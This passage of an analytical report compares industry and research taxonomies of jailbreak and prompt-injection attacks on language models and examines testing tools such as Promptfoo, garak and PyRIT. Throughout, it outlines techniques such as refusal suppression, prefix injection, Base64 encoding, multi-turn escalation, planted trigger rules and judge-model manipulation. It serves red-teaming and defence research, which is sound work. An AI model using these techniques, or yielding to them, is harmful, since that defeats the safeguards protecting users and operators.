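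*Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* (Parker, Simpson and Lu, 2025) separates what an analyst can see from what must be inferred. The visible part has three levels. A prompt is the exact input. A technique is a pattern that recurs across prompts, such as refusal suppression, in which the attacker forbids the model to use the words it would normally use to refuse. A tactic is a group of related techniques, such as Context Manipulation, which includes forging a tool call and forging an earlier conversation. Objectives, such as data theft or damage to a company's reputation, are classified separately from these levels because they rarely show in the prompt.

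This departs from ATT&CK, where the tactic is the intruder's reason for acting. *Updating HiddenLayer’s APE Taxonomy* (Lu, 2026) argues that ATT&CK's arrangement works well for ordinary intrusions but not for prompts, because one kind of prompt can serve many ends. For example, an attacker who gets a model to disregard its operator might want the system prompt, another customer's data or a phishing email. An analyst who has only the prompt can record the technique immediately and add the objective later if the system's response makes it clear.

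Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap and that hostile prompts often combine techniques. They also note that a harmless prompt may match a technique and that a hostile one may use none. For example, someone who simply asks for instructions for a crime has an objective but uses no technique, so if the model answers, the failure fits no category in a list of techniques.

The vendor Lasso also keeps intent separate, but defines a technique as a deliberate change to a prompt meant to raise the chance of getting the desired output. A maintainer could test entries against this definition and drop the ones that make no difference. Palo Alto Networks' *New Frontier of GenAI Threats* instead groups more than 30 techniques by their impact, on the grounds that techniques change and most practitioners care more about the consequences. This grouping suits risk managers, but testers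 also need to know which prompts to write.

HiddenLayer groups techniques into tactics "by the mechanism they exploit", and gives Obfuscation, Context Manipulation and Token Manipulation as examples. It also says that analysts can observe tactics. HiddenLayer is probably using "mechanism" loosely, because these names describe what the attacker does to the text, and an analyst cannot observe the process inside the model by reading a prompt.

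### What did HiddenLayer change in June 2026?

The first version had a flat list of nine objectives: jailbreak, task hijacking, context leakage, tool exploitation, data leakage, toxic output, hallucination, denial of service and filter evasion. Lu admits that the list mixed intents, impacts or types of failure, and methods. Filter evasion, for example, is usually a step towards another objective.

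Suppose a scammer encodes a request to get it past a filter, and the model writes a phishing email. An analyst using the old list could have justified recording this as filter evasion, jailbreak or toxic output. In the new version, the objective is a content policy violation, the subtype is phishing, and the encoding is listed under techniques. Cisco's framework still has the old list's ambiguity because it includes Jailbreak as an objective.

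The new model starts from three categories of impact that computer security has used for decades. Confidentiality concerns the exposure of information, integrity concerns a system doing what it shouldn't, and availability concerns a system that becomes slow, expensive or unusable. The changelog lists nine objectives under confidentiality, nine under integrity and four under availability. The objectives include leaking one customer's data to another, making an unauthorised change to a record, and "denial of wallet", which means running up the victim's bill.

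Only content policy violations have subtypes. Lu calls this a practical choice, since companies watch these boundaries most closely, and is willing to add subtypes to other objectives if they become too broad. The subtype records the kind of content the attacker requested, but whether producing it breaks the rules depends on the system's policy.

Integrity is a broad category in this arrangement. It includes both an agent that alters a payment and a chatbot that writes an extremist essay, although NVIDIA would send the first to a security red team and the second to a content red team. A manager who reads only the top level of a report couldn't tell the two failures apart. Hallucination also remains on the list of objectives, even though models hallucinate without any attacker.

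The list of techniques became shorter. Lu added three:

- Pretexting invents a story that makes a forbidden request seem legitimate.
- Refusal Hijacking gets the model to include the forbidden material in its refusal.
- Safety / Judge Model Manipulation targets a second model that checks the first one's work.

Lu removed four techniques (ASCII-Art, Zero-Shot Prompting, Overflow-Induced Amnesia and Attack Concatenation) and demoted three others to subtypes or examples of broader techniques. Language Blindspotting, for instance, is now part of Translated Language. Language Completion Games absorbed the Linguistic Decomposition Attack. Some entries changed only in name, such as Templating, which became Response Priming.

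Zero-Shot Prompting was removed because it was too broad and overlapped with ordinary use. Lu gives general reasons for the other removals: entries were too broad, poorly motivated or better treated as subtypes. None of these reasons is that an attack had stopped working, so the removal of the ASCII art entry isn't a reason for a company that tested for it in 2025 to stop.

HiddenLayer also takes outside suggestions and reviews them before adding them. It asks contributors for a distinct approach, "not just a minor wording variation of an existing prompt", and prefers techniques seen in real systems, credible research or repeatable tests. Requiring a distinct approach is sensible but leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgment, because a variation that looks minor to a person may greatly change a model's response.

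### Delivery and phrasing at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike, a large security vendor, gives each attack at least two labels, whereas HiddenLayer would start with one. In its *What is prompt injection?*, codes beginning with IM (injection method) record how the hostile instruction reaches the model, and codes beginning with PT (prompting technique) record how the attacker phrases or packages it. A retrieved PDF that falsely claims to come from the compliance department would get an IM code for the document and a PT code for the false authority.

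The split is useful because different people can address each half. The team that runs a company's document search can remove hidden text from PDFs without understanding persuasion. Whoever decides what the assistant may do can require a second check on any request that claims special authority, wherever it came from. The split also lets a tester hold one half fixed and vary the other.

For teaching, CrowdStrike groups its codes into four broader classes: overt, indirect, social or cognitive, and evasive. These classes bring back some of the mixing of delivery and phrasing that the codes avoid. The indirect class describes how an attack is delivered and the other three describe how it is phrased, so the PDF belongs to two classes. CrowdStrike also treats jailbreaks as a subset of prompt injection. Prompt injection is CrowdStrike's whole subject, but it is one of twelve strategies in the interview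 study and a single technique in ATLAS, so counts of "prompt injection techniques" from different sources are not comparable.

### Why does CrowdStrike's count keep rising?

The list began at Pangea, a security company that CrowdStrike later acquired. Pangea's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods*, a poster by James Hoagland, covered over 150 methods. CrowdStrike's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* gave the same figure after the acquisition. The poster's download page, CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods*, later gave the total as more than 185. In July 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced 18 additions and a total of over 200, and it now gives a total of more than 220.

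Most of CrowdStrike's list seems to be about phrasing. The July additions include PT0201, a phrasing entry, and IM0018, a delivery entry. If CrowdStrike numbers its entries in order, the list had about eleven phrasing entries for every delivery entry.

The announcement describes five of the 18 additions. Two of these were already known attacks when CrowdStrike added them to its list. Cognitive Token Suppression blocks the words a model would use to refuse or apologise, which is close to the refusal suppression that Parker and colleagues described a year earlier. Special Token Injection imitates role tags and similar markers. HiddenLayer already had an entry for it, and people in the interview study were using stop sequences in the winter of 2022.

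Algorithmic Payload Decomposition breaks an instruction into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put together. CrowdStrike's general guide also mentions fragmentation as a form of evasion, so this technique looks like a more specific version of a familiar one.

The remaining two techniques result more from changes in the systems under attack. In Trigger-Activated Rule Addition, the attacker plants a rule that does nothing until a certain word or event comes up. This is a much bigger problem for an assistant that handles email all day than for a chatbot that answers one question. In Unwitting User Context-Data Injection, the attacker gets an innocent user to put hostile text somewhere an AI system will later read, such as a customer record. The scope for this attack has widened because companies now connect models to customer records.

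The growth therefore has several causes, and judging from this small sample, genuinely new attacks are probably not the main one. This is only a rough judgment, because thirteen of the additions are missing from the comparison and the earlier rise from 150 to 185 came without a similar account. CrowdStrike also has a reason to prefer a large number, since it calls its taxonomy the industry's largest and ends the announcement by recommending its own product for detecting these attacks.

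HiddenLayer shortened its list three weeks before CrowdStrike lengthened its own. These totals, like the ATLAS counts, depend heavily on how editors handle variants. A long, finely divided list can still be useful, because a tester needs separate labels to report that a detector catches fragmented instructions but misses delayed ones.

### An independent guide

The Arcanum taxonomy, a free guide for auditors and penetration testers, has grown even faster. Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy 1.6.1*, a newsletter post by the taxonomy's creator, reports a rise from 107 to 172 entries. The additions include 41 techniques, 12 evasions and 9 intents (attackers' goals). CrowdStrike's total doesn't seem to include intents.

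The post presents its new techniques as what works in 2026, but at least two of them, Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking, are older. In Crescendo, the attacker starts with an innocent question and escalates over several messages. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the conversation with invented examples of compliance. Microsoft's documentation for PyRIT, its open-source red-teaming toolkit, cites work from 2024 for both.

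Arcanum sorts its entries into four groups: what the attacker wants, how they manipulate the model, how they get past filters, and where the hostile text enters. The first group covers the objectives that HiddenLayer treats separately, and the last covers the delivery routes that CrowdStrike treats separately. Arcanum also distinguishes fooling the model from fooling a filter in front of it, which require different fixes.

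Poetry shows why this distinction is hard to apply. Inie and colleagues list it under switching genres, next to games and forum posts, because the attacker is borrowing a literary form. Executive Offense lists it as an evasion, because verse can get a request past a filter. The filter's owner can retrain it if it is at fault, but if the model itself is more lenient toward requests in verse, a better filter may only hide the problem. The same poem could exploit either weakness, depending on the system, so a tester can't choose the right group by reading the poem. The label "switching genres" avoids this difficulty by describing only the form, but it doesn't indicate what to fix.

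Arcanum is easier to cite than most catalogues because every entry has a permanent code, and most entries also list the equivalent names in OWASP, ATLAS or NIST. It also flags attacks that need access to a model's internals, so a tester who can only send messages to a public chatbot can skip them. Anyone can propose an entry, and the latest version includes the first technique contributed by a user.

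### Grouping by how the test is made

Users of Promptfoo's testing tool have to run attacks and pay for them, which is a practical reason to organise them differently. In Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies*, a plugin generates the hostile content and a strategy determines how to deliver it. The page lists 32 strategies: 14 static, ten dynamic, four multi-turn, one regression and three custom.

A static strategy applies a fixed transformation, such as Base64 or a well-known jailbreak template, and needs no second model. Static attacks take little compute, but Promptfoo warns that they are easy to detect and that developers have often patched their models against them. A dynamic strategy uses an attacking model to revise the prompt in response to the target's answers. Multi-turn strategies do this over a conversation, so they need an application that remembers earlier messages. Retry, the only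 regression strategy, adds past failures to the new test so that developers can check whether a fix has lasted.

These groups help with planning. A team with an hour and a small budget can run the static strategies, and a team whose product answers each request separately can leave out the multi-turn ones. Promptfoo also rates each strategy's cost as low, medium, high or variable, and lists an expected gain in success rate.

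The static, dynamic and multi-turn groups are much less informative about the attacks themselves. Role-play could be static if it comes from a template and dynamic if an attacking model generates it. Escalation, which Inie and colleagues count as a form of persuasion, is in the multi-turn group because it takes several messages. The dynamic group also combines dissimilar techniques, including a method that searches for effective text using gradients (calculations of how small changes to the input affect the output) and strategies named after their appearance, such as academic citation and mathematical notation.

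Some of Promptfoo's 32 strategies are not attacks in the ordinary sense. "Basic" sends the plugin's content unchanged, which is useful for comparison, and "Layer" applies other strategies one after another. The total is therefore higher than the number of attacks.

### The lists inside garak and PyRIT

NVIDIA's garak is a free scanner that sends test prompts to a model and checks the answers. NVIDIA compares it to nmap, a program network administrators use to find open connections. Its unit is the probe, code that tries to cause a particular failure. The *garak* package page groups the modules mostly by the kind of failure, such as data leakage, harmful content or misinformation. One group, "agents and multimodal", is based on the type of system instead.

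This grouping matters less than it would in a printed list because each probe also has tags from several outside schemes, including OWASP's risks, CWE and the techniques from the interview study, which was co-written by two people who also worked on garak. Users can run only the probes with a certain tag, or sort one set of results by different taxonomies. Somebody still has to assign the tags correctly, but the developers don't have to reorganise the probes when OWASP publishes a new edition of its list.

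PyRIT keeps attacks separate from converters, which change a prompt before the tool sends it. Attacks are single-turn or multi-turn, much as in Promptfoo. Microsoft's *pyrit prompt converter* reference groups the converters mainly by medium: text to text, audio, image, video and file. Two other groups cover changes to part of a prompt and changes that a person reviews. Encoding a prompt and translating it into French both count as text to text, even though they may test different abilities. This grouping suits a programmer, who mainly needs to know whether the target accepts the output.

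Microsoft invites outsiders to add attacks from the research literature, which it says describes hundreds. It also asks them to report any attack that doesn't fit the tool's model. This request is useful because a list built from a template will otherwise tend to miss attacks the template can't express.

The published sizes of these tools are hard to compare. NVIDIA advertises "over 120 vulnerability categories" for garak. According to the documentation for *Augustus*, a competing scanner, Augustus has more than 210 probes, garak has more than 160, and Promptfoo has 119 plugins and 36 strategies. A probe may send one prompt or hundreds, so none of these figures measures how thoroughly a tool tests a model.

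Several maintainers also earn money from the problem they catalogue. This gives them access to real attacks that academics would struggle to get, but also a reason to make the field look large and complicated. HiddenLayer's red team uses its taxonomy in client engagements, and 0DIN reserves the full content of its vulnerability feed for paying customers. NVIDIA's interest is less direct. Its *Create an Auditor Configuration* describes an auditing service that runs garak's probes.

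| Catalogue and maintainer | Unit of entry | Grouping principle | Size | Adding or retiring entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview study, Inie and colleagues | Technique | What attackers think they are doing | 12 strategies, 35 techniques (one listed twice) | Fixed when the study ended |
| Jailbreak Taxonomy, 0DIN; sells a vulnerability feed | Technique | As in the interview study | 12 strategies, 43 techniques | Nine techniques added; a catch-all takes unlisted encodings |
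| APE, HiddenLayer; sells testing and defences | Technique, with objectives kept apart | What the attacker does to the text | 22 objectives in the 2026 changelog; techniques down by four | Must be a distinct approach; editors review, merge and remove |
| Prompt injection taxonomy, CrowdStrike; sells defences | Injection method or prompting technique | Delivery and phrasing | Over 220 | Adds in batches, including 18 in July 2026 |
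| Arcanum taxonomy, Executive Offense | Intent, technique, evasion or input | Goal, manipulation, filter evasion and point of entry | 172 | Open to contributions; codes stay the same |
| Red team strategies, Promptfoo; makes the testing tool | Strategy | How the tool produces the test | 32 | Users can write their own |
| garak, NVIDIA; offers an auditing service | Probe | Mostly the kind of failure, with tags from other schemes | Over 120 categories | Open-source contributions |
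| PyRIT, Microsoft; also sells AI products | Attack or converter | Number of turns for attacks, mostly medium for converters | Two groups of attacks, seven of converters | Invites attacks from research papers and reports of any that don't fit |

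## Do research taxonomies that claim to sort by mechanism do so?

Research taxonomies that claim to sort by mechanism do so only in part. The one that comes closest dates from 2023 and has just two categories, and outsiders can't fully check it. Later taxonomies have more categories, but many of these describe what a prompt looks like or how someone made it, much as the industry guides do.

### Two causes proposed in 2023

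*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes for the jailbreaks then circulating online, one of which it called competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two aims conflict with the third. For example, the attacker can ask the model to begin its answer by agreeing enthusiastically. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless. A refusal is then an unlikely continuation, because people rarely agree warmly to something and refuse it in the next sentence.

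The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a vast range of text before its safety training, which covers much less. It can therefore pick up an ability, such as reading Base64, without learning to refuse harmful requests that require it.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas with ablations, in which they changed the part of an attack that was supposed to matter and kept the rest. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming material and labelled the answers by hand. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests when they were sent without an attack. It complied with 22% when the prompt dictated an enthusiastic opening and 6% when it dictated a plain greeting. It complied with 25% when instructions ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, and with none when those instructions were reversed.

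Few taxonomies come with this kind of evidence, though there isn't much of it. The enthusiastic opening worked on seven of 32 requests (22%) and the other opening on two (6%), a difference of only five requests. Neither opening ever worked on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which competing objectives alone can't explain.

The Base64 attack, Wei and colleagues' clearest example of mismatched generalisation, also seems to depend partly on another mechanism. It worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 when both the request and the answer were in Base64, but on 9% when only the request was encoded and 6% when only the answer was. If the attack worked only because GPT-4 had never learned to refuse encoded requests, encoding the request should have been enough. Wei and colleagues infer that the start of the model's own answer influences whether it goes on to refuse, which the enthusiastic opening also exploits.

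Wei and colleagues used the two causes to make predictions. They argued that larger models would still have competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what developers train for. They expected mismatched generalisation to get worse if models gained abilities faster than safety training could cover them. Results from the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo fit this prediction, since the Base64 attack worked on only 3% of requests and 91% of the answers were unclear, apparently because the model couldn't read the encoding. Wei and colleagues also predicted that a filter less capable than the model it protects would miss attacks that only the model can read.

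Claude v1.3 had a narrower defence, as Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play. It refused every role-play attack, and also a harmless request in the same role-play format. But at least one of the other attacks succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

It is easy to attribute an attack to mismatched generalisation after it has succeeded. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the details of these models' training private, so an outsider who says that safety training didn't cover an attack may be inferring this from the attack's success. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could only confirm their hypotheses indirectly.

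Researchers still use the two causes to explain attacks, sometimes citing both for the same attack. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) attributes the success of multi-turn attacks both to a conflict between following instructions and staying safe and to a shortage of multi-turn conversations in safety training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair a prominent hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for some failures as "insufficiently understood". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses combined attacks to test mismatched generalisation again.

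### What should a mechanism category do?

The ablations suggest a test for any category presented as a mechanism. The category should name a process in the model or the surrounding system that causes the attack to work, and it should be possible to describe that process without referring to how the prompt looks or whether the attack worked.

A tester who knows why a prompt works should be able to predict which variants will succeed. Those predictions have to include prompts that look different but work for the same reason, and exclude prompts that only look similar. A category called "prompts that dictate the opening words" would include both the enthusiastic agreement and the plain greeting, although only the agreement did much better than the bare request. The competing-objectives explanation gives a reason to expect that difference.

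A mechanism category should also let a developer predict which defence will work. If a model obeys encoded requests because its safety training contained none, training it to refuse them should help, but training it to refuse role-play shouldn't. A surface category doesn't reliably allow such predictions, because it may combine failures that need different fixes, like those of the bookshop and the shoe shop in the first section.

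A proposed cause can still be wrong, but researchers can test it by checking whether its predictions fail. They can't test a list of prompt styles this way, because no predictions follow from it.

### Sorting by the model's abilities

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu et al., 2025) surveys 129 papers and sorts attack strategies by the model capability each one exploits. Completion Compliance uses a model's tendency to continue the text in front of it. Instruction Indirection uses its ability to follow elaborate instructions. Generalization Glide uses abilities that carry over to other languages, ciphers and role-play.

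A model's ability only partly explains why an attack works, since a model that refuses a harmful request in Catalan may read Catalan just as well as one that complies. Lin and colleagues complete the explanation in their text, where they attribute Completion Compliance and Instruction Indirection to conflicts with safety training, and Generalization Glide to a gap in that training. Their scheme is therefore largely a more detailed version of Wei and colleagues' two causes.

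Sorting attacks by mechanism does produce testable predictions. If attacks in less common languages work because safety training neglects those languages, safety training in them should help. Lin and colleagues describe two groups that tried this. One reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 0.8 to 0.6, but measured usefulness also fell, from 0.45 to 0.35. The other reduced harmful answers by 10–30% in widely used languages and by less than 10% in rarer ones, and suspected that the difficulty begins before safety training. Uneven safety training therefore seems to be part of the cause, but probably not all of it.

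The survey departs from its own principle in its fourth area, Model Manipulation, which covers changes to a model's settings, internal activity or weights. It groups these attacks by the access they need rather than the ability they exploit. The other boundaries are also loose. Lin and colleagues mention one of Wei and colleagues' attacks, a classification task written as JSON (a common data format), under both Completion Compliance and Instruction Indirection.

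These taxonomies classify automated attacks more carefully. They list programs that search for working prompts separately from the strategies, and describe each program by what it searches through, its goal and how it moves from one attempt to the next. The same program could look for agreeable openings in one run and ciphers in another, so knowing which program an attacker used doesn't reveal why the target complied.

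### Sorting by point of entry

Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, don't claim to sort by mechanism. They sort by the point in development or deployment where the attacker gets in, and order the groups by how much access each requires:

- Jailbreak attacks need only the application's input box.
- Direct attacks need the programming interface, stored data or a stand-in model.
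- Infusion attacks plant instructions in material that the model will read, such as retrieved documents.
- Inference-time attacks need the model's weights or internal activity.
- Training-time attacks need the weights, the training process and enough computing power to use them.

Verma and colleagues chose this order because it shows what an attacker must be able to do and where defenders should concentrate. A company worried about a hostile journalist can start with the input box, while tampering with training is more likely to come from an insider or a government. They think sorting by type of harm suits policymakers better than practitioners who need to find the point of failure.

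The scheme mostly follows its principle, with some exceptions that the paper acknowledges. It groups the lower levels "more loosely", and some attacks that use gradients appear under both direct and training-time attacks. An attacker can use gradients to compute a prompt on a model they fully control and then send it to one they can only query, so it matters which model the access refers to.

Sorting attacks by entry point produces different groups from sorting them by mechanism. Both of Wei and colleagues' causes fall in the jailbreak group, because an attacker can exploit either from the input box. Prompt injection is split between two groups, with the direct form under jailbreak attacks and the indirect form under infusion attacks, although the model may be making the same mistake in both.

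Verma and colleagues describe how researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat text endlessly. OpenAI then prohibited such requests in its terms of service. Verma and colleagues also cite the researchers' warning that fixing an exploit doesn't necessarily fix the underlying vulnerability.

### The red-teaming challenge in Rome

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, call their taxonomy "mechanism-oriented" and tried it on data they collected themselves. At Sapienza University of Rome, 48 participants from a master's course each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Groups worked on nine tasks, including eliciting biased or dangerous answers, provoking hallucinations and extracting a hidden word from the system prompt. The participants wrote mostly in Italian and produced 1,364 conversations,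 and the attack succeeded in 185 of them.

The taxonomy has three levels. For example, the family for impersonation and fiction contains the technique Role Play, which contains the variant Virtual AI, where the attacker asks the model to play a different AI system. Giarrusso and colleagues labelled the conversations by hand and could give each one several labels. Neither the preprint nor the version for a 2026 conference reports how often annotators agreed, which is a serious omission for a scheme with overlapping categories.

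| Family | What defines it | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Poisoning | Examples, false premises or gradual escalation in the conversation | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and Fictional Scenarios | A role, story or innocent setting | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Argument, emotion or pressure | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive Overload and Attention Misalignment | Complexity or distraction | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
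| Goal-Conflicting | Instructions that compete with safety training | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege Escalation | A claim or show of special authority | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and Obfuscation | Disguised text | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |

Direct requests with no technique succeeded in 6.4% of 110 conversations. Ready-made triggers that other researchers had found with search programs did best, at 23.5% of 51. (In this taxonomy data poisoning means steering a conversation. OWASP and most others use the term for tampering with training data.)

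Giarrusso and colleagues say that each family has a "primary mechanism" by which it gets past the safeguards. They equate Goal-Conflicting with competing objectives, and Encoding and Obfuscation with mismatched generalisation, so these two families name causes. Cognitive Overload names a possible cause, diverted attention, but they didn't measure the model's attention. The remaining families mostly describe what the attacker writes. Giarrusso and colleagues also refer to "linguistic and strategic mechanisms", which may better describe what they sorted by.

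The families are not much use for predicting which variants will succeed. Prefix Injection, a Goal-Conflicting technique that dictates the answer's opening, succeeded in 31.1% of the conversations that combined it with other techniques. By subtraction, the rest of the family succeeded about 10% of the time. That gap is larger than the one between the best and worst families in the table.

The ranking of the families is also shaky. Participants chose their own techniques, and any technique they often used to get round an arbitrary restriction would look more effective, because that task had an unusually high success rate of 48%. The seven families' successes add up to 311, although only 185 conversations succeeded, because a conversation with several labels counts once for each family. A family can therefore get credit for a success that another family's technique caused.

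### Did the taxonomy help a detector?

Giarrusso and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to judge whether users were attempting a jailbreak, with and without the taxonomy in its instructions. They tested it on 91 successful attacks, excluding those on the system prompt and its restrictions, where malicious intent is a matter of opinion. GPT-5 detected 65.9% of the attacks without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. It caught 13 attacks only with the taxonomy and 2 only without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

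However, all 91 conversations were attacks. A detector that called every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100%, so the experiment can't show whether detection became more accurate or just flagged more conversations. A fair test would include harmless conversations that resemble attacks, such as a novelist's request for help writing a villain.

A further experiment suggests that suspicion explains much of the gain. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to name the techniques in each attack and measured recall, the share of the human annotators' labels that it found. With the taxonomy, recall rose from 0.22 to 0.26 for families, from 0.14 to 0.20 for techniques and from 0.17 to 0.23 for variants. GPT-5 still missed about three quarters of the family labels, so it was probably not recognising mechanisms in most of the attacks it flagged. Some of the misses could be due to annotator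 error, but nobody can tell how many without a figure for agreement between the annotators.

Even a real improvement in detection wouldn't show that sorting by mechanism helped. Giarrusso and colleagues didn't compare their taxonomy with a plain list of prompt styles, which might have helped GPT-5 just as much.

### Seven categories and their mechanisms

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim to sort by mechanism. They sort 34 attack methods into seven categories and write that each category "is defined by a distinct underlying mechanism". When a method could belong to several categories, they choose the one that matches its dominant mechanism.

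| Category | What puts an attack in it | What this describes |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob-based | The attacker uses probabilities, scores or gradients to choose the next attempt | How the attacker searches |
| LLM-based | Another model writes and refines the prompts | Who writes the prompt |
| Template-based | The attacker starts from complete prompts and varies them | Where the prompt comes from |
| Multi-round-based | The attacker builds up to the request over several messages | How the prompt arrives |
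| Shuffle-based | The attacker reorders text or adds spaces or separators | What the prompt looks like |
| Strategy-based | A person designs a persuasive or procedural framing | What the prompt says |
| Flaw-based | The attack exploits a weakness of a particular model, such as poor handling of some languages | Why the target fails |

All the categories except Flaw-based are defined by what the attacker does. Flaw-based is defined by the target's failure, and it is a loose category because every successful jailbreak exploits some weakness.

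If a tester writes a role-play prompt by hand and an attacking model later produces the same prompt word for word, Xu and colleagues would file the first under Strategy-based and the second under LLM-based. But the target receives identical text, so its reason for complying must be the same. Giarrusso and colleagues avoid this problem by surveying automated attacks in an appendix, separately from the seven families. They say that they group these attacks by how attackers generate them.

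Xu and colleagues discuss causes elsewhere in the paper, and different categories share some of them. They attribute the reach of one logprob-based attack to models' tendency to continue from an agreeable first word, and the success of strategy-based attacks to models' tendency to be helpful and follow instructions. Both are forms of competing objectives. Xu and colleagues also say that multi-round attacks work because safety training contains mostly short exchanges. Lin and colleagues' survey similarly attributes the success of the multilingual attack, which Xu and colleagues file under Flaw-based, to safety training that covers some languages poorly. Four of the seven categories thus share two causes, competing objectives and gaps in safety training. For LLM-based attacks, Xu and colleagues mention scale, creativity and low effort, which explain why attackers like the method but not why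 it works.

The number of messages could be part of a mechanism category if someone stated precisely why multi-message attacks work. If models fail because their safety training lacked long conversations, a long harmless chat before the request should work about as well as gradual escalation, and safety training on long conversations should stop both. If models fail because each small step makes the next seem acceptable, the harmless chat should do little. The label "multi-round" covers both causes, so it gives no basis for predicting either result.

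The categories are not a good guide to defences either. In Xu and colleagues' own benchmark, the LlamaGuard filter cut the success of one strategy-based attack on a Mistral model by 96%, but cut the success of another by only 33%.

Their scheme still helps testers plan by showing which attacks need the target's gradients or a second model. But Xu and colleagues already have separate columns for access, feedback and the need for another model.

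### What if nobody knows the cause?

A defender of these taxonomies could reply that the test above asks too much. *Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024), a guide for practitioners mainly from IBM Research, points out that the elements that make an attack succeed are hard to identify and may work only in combination. Someone who has to publish a catalogue this year can't wait for an explanation of every entry.

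Causes may also differ between models. In Wei and colleagues' study, one popular role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% to GPT-4 and none to Claude v1.3. They also tested three combined attacks, each adding techniques to the one before. The success rate rose from 56% to 69% to 94% on GPT-4, but on Claude it rose from 66% to 84% and then slipped to 81%, so the last additions apparently helped only on GPT-4. Anyone who names the dominant mechanism of a combined attack therefore has to specify the model and decide how to divide the credit among techniques that work together.

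Not every defender needs to know the mechanism. An input filter processes only the text, so surface style may be a good guide to what it will catch. Rawat and colleagues note that elaborate role-play is often easy for a classifier to detect because of its distinctive language and formatting, and that an application which accepts only short English sentences may not need a defence against encoded requests. But filters can also rely too much on surface style. Many examples in one dataset of attacks begin with nearly the same phrase, and Rawat and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on them could learn the phrase and miss attacks worded differently.

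These are good reasons to keep categories based on appearance or production and to accept some judgment in sorting, but not to call the categories mechanisms. An editor could record the technique, add a suspected cause in a separate field, and mark how well anyone has tested it, much as MITRE now marks the evidence behind each technique in ATLAS. Testers can often run a first check without access to the model's internals, by changing the part of the prompt that is supposed to matter and repeating the attack on several models. The cause should be listed as "unknown" until someone has run such a check.

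## What are catalogues used for in testing?

Testers use catalogues to decide what to test, generate the tests, report what they covered, recheck old failures, name and share findings, train detectors, and show auditors what they did. Each use needs a different kind of entry, so a catalogue that works well for one can be nearly useless for another.

### Deciding what to test

A test programme usually starts with threat modelling, or working out who might attack a system, what they could reach and what damage they could do. A catalogue gives the team reminders and a common vocabulary. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, suggests ATLAS for this because it has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise". Teams can also treat ATLAS as a checklist, which is one reason to start from the possible impact, as Microsoft's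 red team does.

Much of scoping is deciding which tests to leave out. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins, each of which generates tests for one kind of failure, and explains which to omit. A model tested on its own has no database behind it, so tests for SQL injection would waste money. Access control tests are unnecessary if all users have the same permissions. Promptfoo also advises omitting "injection attacks" for a system that only takes a prompt and returns an answer. It presumably means SQL and shell injection, because a user can still type a prompt injection into such a system.

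To help testers scope a test, a catalogue entry should state what a system must have for the attack to be possible, such as tools, a memory or documents from strangers. "Role-play" is a poor entry for scoping because anyone can try it on any chatbot.

### From ten plugins to 250 tests

Suppose a furniture shop wants to test a support chatbot that can look up orders. The team chooses ten plugins, including ones for leaks of customer data, unauthorised promises and insults. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes the parts of the process, which goes roughly like this:

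1. The team describes the chatbot's purpose, its users and what they may access.
2. For each plugin, an attacking model uses this description to write hostile requests. The plugin determines what the request tries to elicit or break. It might aim for a refund that the shop never authorised.
3. A strategy determines how the request reaches the chatbot. One strategy rewrites it in Base64, while another works up to it over several messages.
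4. The tool sends the result to the target, which can be a bare model, a web service or a page that the tool operates through a browser.
5. A grader, usually another language model, reads the answer and decides whether the chatbot failed.
6. The report gives the type of vulnerability, its severity, the method of attack and possible fixes.

The grader's criteria come with the plugin and stay the same across strategies, so a promised refund counts as a failure whether the request was plain or encoded, and the team can compare the results.

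Each Promptfoo plugin generates five tests by default, according to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, so ten plugins generate 50. Applying four strategies to all of them adds 4 × 50 = 200 more. The tool keeps the original 50 unless the team turns them off, as Promptfoo's *Basic Strategy* explains, so the total is 250. If one of the four strategies is Basic, which leaves the tests unchanged, only the other three add tests, and the total is 50 + 150 = 200.

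Running every test in three languages would bring the total to 750, and repeating those for both ordinary customers and administrators would bring it to 1,500. The chatbot may receive far more messages than that, because some strategies revise a prompt many times or hold a conversation for each test.

A program can generate tests only from entries that it can carry out. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues make this a formal requirement in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), written for the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and give "indirect reasoning abuse" as an example of a category too abstract to test. IBM's *ARES Strategies*, the catalogue of another testing tool, links most of its entries to code. Its entry for encoding has 13 variants, from hexadecimal to Braille, and two ways of checking the answer, by exact or approximate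 match.

### A run with three plugins

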